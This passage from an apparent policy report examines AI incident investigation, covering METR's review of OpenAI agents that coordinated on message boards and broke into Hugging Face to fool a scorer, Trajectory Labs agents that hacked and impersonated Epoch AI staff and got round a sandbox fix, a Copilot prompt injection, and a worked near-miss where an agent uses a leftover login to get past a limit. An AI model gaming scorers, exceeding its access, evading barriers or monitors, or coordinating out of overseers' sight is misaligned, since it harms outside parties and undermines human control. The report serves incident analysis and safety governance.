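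The investigation also corrected the explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR found that, within hours of finding each other, agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

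About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some refused to take part. METR searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

### Objections to the terms

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. OpenAI had set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. The list left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July was also out of scope.

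The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, which confirms that agents were already using a message board on 26 June. They were not asked to examine why staff let the evaluation continue or approved the restart, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so the account of who knew what still depends on OpenAI.

Other critics objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. For example, OpenAI limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed details of how the main model was trained. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. A company that is a party to an NTSB investigation also supplies much of the evidence, but does not set the scope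 or edit the findings.

METR accepted the terms partly because it needs good working relationships with AI companies, and because a harsh experience might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. This unusually honest admission supports the critics' point. The wording is probably somewhat gentler than an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have used.

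Refusing would probably have left the public with only OpenAI's account, including the wrong motive. OpenAI also gave the team more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete, which a company that only wanted a favourable report might not have done. The investigation seems trustworthy on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but is little help on what the company did. State officials may learn more about the company's actions because they can demand documents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the reports came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

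### Assessors inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders longer-term access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Unlike bank examiners, METR has no legal authority and depends on its agreement with the company.

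In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The main improvement is timing. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach arrived more than two weeks after it ended, and more than three weeks after OpenAI wiped the first message board. An assessor already there in late May could have asked the internal team what it had seen and whom it had told. But each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so this would help only if the scope covered research models OpenAI never planned to release and the decisions of the staff who run them.

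## Designing incident analysis for AI developers

Most events in an AI company's logs are far smaller than the Hugging Face breach. Suppose a developer tests an agent by asking it to summarise a firm's sales using only the files on its own machine. One of those files is missing. After about 200 actions, the agent finds a login that an earlier job left behind and uses it to request the file from an outside storage site. A network filter blocks the request, so the agent estimates the missing data and finishes the task.

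Nobody was harmed, and many companies would log the blocked request without investigating it. Experience in aviation, medicine and nuclear power gives good reasons to investigate. But the methods used in those fields need some changes for an AI system that can try again, runs in thousands of copies, and makes decisions its developers can replay.

### What counts as a near miss

Safety investigators usually define a near miss by the harm that could have followed. Wei and Heim (2026) do the same for AI in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. This definition is hard to apply here because nobody knows what the agent would have done once inside the storage site.

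*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, uses "super intelligence" as these US agencies now do, to mean advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. It defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. Staff can apply this definition without guessing who might have been hurt.

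The definition still leaves some cases unclear. The blocked request looks like a near miss, but the agent had already used a login that nobody gave it, which might count as a control incident. Developers could avoid this problem by recording any uninstructed attempt to cross a limit, even a blocked one, if one more failed barrier could have led to harm or loss of control.

It also helps if the definition does not depend on which department notices the event. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki as a message board, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had handled the breach as a security incident but thought the wiki incident looked like a research finding.

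*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred, and companies have no common way to sort alerts by severity. There is also no agreement on what incident reports are for, or on whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. For example, OpenAI disclosed that in 27 of its own summaries, an unreleased model had written instructions to ignore its developers. Investigators could count these as one event when looking for the cause and as 27 when measuring frequency.

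Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in use. That leaves out training and testing, where the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents happened.

### Which rules cover near misses and internal tests

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four types involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This type can apply before anyone is hurt, but it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

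The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Would it cover the blocked request? | Does it cover internal tests? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Only if the event meets the narrow definition | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
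| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not, for the same reason | As in California | Set separately from the shared definition |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not | Unclear for tests that harm nobody outside | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US agencies' practices | Yes, as a near miss or an incident | Yes, these are their main subject | Voluntary |

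According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a process for doing so.

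GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Cover training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out legal protection for early and candid reports.
- Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

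The first two would do most to close the gap, but a duty to report every blocked request would give the regulator too many reports to handle. A severity threshold could prevent this if lawmakers write it carefully. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws. Companies then left thefts unreported even when the thieves had also taken the encryption keys. An exemption for anything that happens "in a test" would encourage similar underreporting by AI developers.

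These rules also concentrate on the largest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No single company would be able to report what such a worm did.

### The records that investigators need

Air-crash investigators start with the flight recorder. An AI agent's transcript can hold much more, but it may not include the software, tools and training behind the agent's actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three types and matches each to the records that could reveal it.

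| Type of cause | What it covers | Possible causes of the blocked request | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Training rewarded getting round obstacles | Training documents, change logs, logs from the surrounding software |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The missing file and the leftover login | The user's instructions, data from outside sources, tool versions and errors |
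| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent overlooked or misread the rule about local files | Written reasoning, outputs and actions |

"Cognitive" refers only to visible mistakes and does not imply a human-like mind. These errors occur closest to the event, much like Reason's active failures, and the other two types of cause make them possible. To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the exact model version, its settings and access to run it.

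Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed. They could not tell whether the model had misclassified the commands hidden in the email as a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two failures would need different fixes, and only the private logs could show which had occurred.

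The framework barely covers managers and staff. It would capture why OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, but not why people let the June evaluation continue. Developers should therefore also record who saw each alert, what they concluded and who approved a restart.

Companies need to keep these records longer than they might expect. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation. If the company had applied the 30-day limit to its tests, it would have deleted the records of the January break-in months before discovering it in August. Deleting customers' conversations protects their privacy, but most test transcripts contain little private data, so developers could reasonably keep them for years.

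Investigators also need to check the agent's own account against independent evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. A separate system that the agent cannot edit should therefore record the agent's network requests and file changes.

### Screening by potential harm

Developers can ask the two questions used in Event Risk Classification: how bad would the credible accident have been, and which barriers remained? If the filter had let the request through, the agent would have been logged in to another company's system and could have read or changed other people's files. The filter was the only remaining barrier, and when engineers inspect it, they find that it checks web requests but not the separate route that agents use to install software.

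An AI agent might search for a gap in the remaining barriers, a possibility that aviation analysts can usually ignore with aircraft. Developers should therefore also ask what the agent would have tried next, which they can find out by replaying the run in a sealed copy of the environment. Suppose the agent tries the unfiltered route in 8 of 200 replays, or 4 per cent. At that rate, developers could expect about 40 of every 1,000 agents that met the same block to look for a way round it and find one, so the event deserves a full investigation.

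Finding the cause can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor for the American intelligence agencies. It recommends that every AI system have a plan, written before release, for what to do with the system until the cause is found. For the blocked request, staff should first copy the logs and the machine's state, so that the repair does not destroy the evidence. They could then delete the login, close the second route and pause similar tests, all on the same day.

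### The team and its independence

This investigation needs a security engineer, a post-training specialist, and someone who built the test. An alignment researcher from another group should lead, so that the people who designed the test do not judge their own work. Each member should write down a likely cause before the team meets, because the security engineer may otherwise persuade everyone that a leftover login fully explains the incident. A statistician could help plan the replays.

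The NTSB has companies supply facts but excludes them from the analysis. AI developers could do the same with their own staff. They should also include the suppliers of test environments in investigations, since Anthropic's break-ins began with a misunderstanding between the company and its supplier.

Someone inside the company can probably lead the investigation of the blocked request. If the agent had entered the storage site, outsiders should have led it. No law guarantees outsiders access, so the developer would have to agree on terms with them before an incident. Those terms should let the investigators follow the evidence into earlier training runs and staff decisions, a freedom METR's team did not have at OpenAI. They should also let the company edit the report only to remove secrets and security details.

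### Testing the rival explanations

The team starts by checking what the model had received. When a run gets long, the agent writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In the logs, the team finds that the last summary before the blocked request left out the rule about local files. This omission is a promising explanation for the request, but there are others, so the team changes one thing at a time and replays each version of the run 200 times.

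| Explanation | Change | Replays in which the agent tries to reach the outside site |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64 (32%) |
| The summary lost the rule | Put the rule back | 30 (15%) |
| The missing file made the task impossible | Supply the file | 2 (1%) |
| The agent thought the login gave it permission | Add a note that the login belongs to another team | 60 (30%) |
| Recent training taught it to get round obstacles | Use the model from before the last stage of training | 22 (11%) |

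In these invented results, the note about the login makes no clear difference, since a gap of four replays could easily be chance. The other three changes do make a clear difference. Supplying the file works best, but files will be missing in real work too, so it would be a poor fix on its own. Restoring the rule roughly halves the attempts. The result for the older model suggests that training played a part, but it does not prove that the rewards were responsible, because that stage of training may also have made the model more capable or persistent.

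The team should then ask why the summary lost the rule. The model wrote the summary, so it might have left the rule out because the rule was inconvenient. To check, the team has the model write 200 new summaries. The model omits the rule from 80 of them and a harmless formatting instruction of similar length from 76. The similar counts suggest that the model omits instructions whether or not they are inconvenient, though the team would want to repeat the comparison with other rules.

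Because every replay starts after the agent has already done 200 actions, the team should also run new tasks from the beginning.

### Choosing a fix and testing it

Hospitals rank physical changes above reminders, and the same order mostly works for AI agents. The strongest fixes are to delete logins automatically at the end of each job and to send all network traffic through one filter. The next strongest is to have the surrounding software add the rule to every summary, so the model cannot lose it. The developer can also give agents a way to report that a task is impossible.

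Retraining a model is harder to place in the ranking. Training hospital staff is a weak action because people forget and new people arrive, whereas retraining changes every copy of the model at once. But the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar tasks, and the developer can't easily tell whether the model has stopped trying to get round obstacles altogether or only in tests.

OpenAI has tested one set of safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved inside the company. The new monitors caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Replays are a good start, but a fix can pass them because engineers built it around those cases.

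An episode in October shows how a plausible fix can fail. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. As a fix, Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back twice, though nobody was harmed.

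For the blocked request, the team should therefore let other agents attack the repaired barriers in a sealed environment and try tasks that the engineers have not seen. If no agent gets out in 300 new runs, the escape rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle. That would mean 200 escapes in 20,000 runs. Most of the effort should go into the barriers, because 300 runs without an escape are not enough to justify relying on the agent's good behaviour.

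The US agencies list verifying and strengthening containment as a separate step before AI agents resume work. As with hospital fixes, someone who did not build the repair should check it before the restart and again later. For AI, that person should also repeat the tests whenever the model or the network changes.

### Reporting and sharing between firms

Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven choices in the design of a reporting system. They found that systems rarely both help people learn and hold them accountable, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information. AI incident reporting could therefore have two channels, one for learning and one for accountability. The table shows one way to make the seven choices for each channel.

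| Choice | Channel for near misses | Channel for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff and developers, to a body that cannot punish them | Developers, victims and others, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety, including break-ins by a model | Safety, security and violations of rights |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards and near misses | Actual harm |
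| Enforcement | Voluntary, except for the most dangerous near misses | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Known to the regulator |
| Action afterwards | Share the lesson | Audits, penalties and public disclosure |

Near-miss reporting systems are usually voluntary, but GovAI wants mandatory reports. As a compromise, regulators could require companies to report only the most dangerous events through the near-miss channel, and penalise only companies that hide them.

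The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual template for voluntary reporting, but it may not transfer well to AI. When American railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely, and their staff have almost no unions to help run such a programme. Anonymity is also weaker in a small industry, because if only five companies could have trained the model in a report, readers may guess which one it was.

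AI companies already share some information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how companies use the agreement. A lesson about faulty summaries could count as a vulnerability, but a company wouldn't obviously think to report it under any of those categories.

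In September, OpenAI set its own deadlines for publicly disclosing safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. Cases that are ready should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice, though legal and security obligations can delay the details.

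The deadlines are an improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October. But the slowest track has no fixed deadline, and it covers the cases most likely to have harmed outsiders. Those cases should also get an early notice within six days. Sidhu and colleagues recommend issuing initial, follow-up and final reports, and marking each entry as known, estimated or unknown.

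### Tens of thousands of alerts

Few companies could assign a team to every blocked request and run 200 replays for each explanation. Nuclear regulators are selective too, and drop most reports at the first screening. Many AI alerts are repeats, so staff can group them by route, tool and barrier, then investigate one or two from each group.

AI reviewers can do much of the sorting. Suppose a company has 30,000 alerts a month, 30 of them dangerous, and an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the rest. People then have to read 27 dangerous cases and about 600 harmless ones. At 20 minutes each, that takes one person about five weeks, compared with five years for the full set.

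Reading a random sample of the alerts that the reviewer dismissed is a useful but limited check. People who read 300 of them would notice if the reviewer had missed hundreds of dangerous cases, but they would have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of the three it did miss.

Companies should use reports from people as well as automated alerts to detect incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. An engineer who thinks a run looks odd needs an easy way to report it, even without an alert.

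### Legal exposure and trade secrets

A frank report can help someone sue the company that wrote it. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records for this reason. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A weak promise of confidentiality could therefore leave investigators with less evidence than before.

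The law could keep a company's analysis of an incident from being used against it in lawsuits while leaving the facts available. American courts already treat NTSB investigations this way. They cannot admit the agency's conclusions in a suit for damages, but the parties can use the facts it gathers. With similar protection, an AI company could write that its staff misjudged an alert, and victims could still obtain the logs. The protection should not cover deliberate concealment or recklessness, because companies would then have a reason to report misconduct as a near miss.

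Companies can usually share what they learn from an incident without revealing trade secrets, because other companies rarely need the secret part. The blocked request, for example, showed that summaries can drop safety rules, that leftover logins make this more dangerous, and that replaying a run can expose the problem. Publishing those findings would not reveal how the company trained its model. A finding about which rewards encouraged the behaviour would be more sensitive, but an outside investigator could examine the training records in private and publish only the general pattern. Companies should fix security flaws before describing them.

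### Models that change faster than lessons spread

A company may have replaced the model by the time it publishes a report, so percentages from replays go out of date quickly. A new model may also behave differently simply because it recognises an old test.

The lessons about tasks and barriers last longer. In September, Anthropic reported that giving one of its models permission to end an impossible task stopped it from continuing. A month later, Trajectory Labs told its agents never to give up on an impossible task, and the results were what Anthropic's finding would predict. The lesson still applied, but either it had not reached the people who needed it or they had not acted on it.

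A shared collection of tests would spread lessons faster than reports do. Each investigation could add a task with a missing file, a leftover login or some other trap, and developers could test every new model on the collection before giving it wider access. Some tasks should stay secret and change regularly, since models may otherwise learn to recognise them in training.

### AI reviewers that share the model's blind spots

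AI investigators can read far more than people can. They can also suggest explanations. In 2024, Simon Mylius used language models to list possible causes for a fault tree, based on incident reports. But AI investigators may accept the same excuses as the model they are reviewing, as Anthropic's monitor and METR's analysis agents sometimes did.

Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, though perhaps not by much. The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in several companies' models, so they may share some weaknesses as reviewers too. It also helps to have one reviewer read only the actions and results, and another read the written reasoning as well. If they disagree, a person should read the case.

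Developers can measure the remaining weakness by planting known cases among the alerts. Suppose they plant 30 plainly harmful transcripts and 30 in which the agent gives a convincing excuse, and the reviewer catches 29 of the first set and 12 of the second. Developers couldn't tell from its overall score of 68 per cent that it missed 18 of the 30 transcripts with a convincing excuse. Planted cases can test only for excuses that somebody has already recognised, so people still need to read some transcripts in full, including a few that every reviewer considered harmless.
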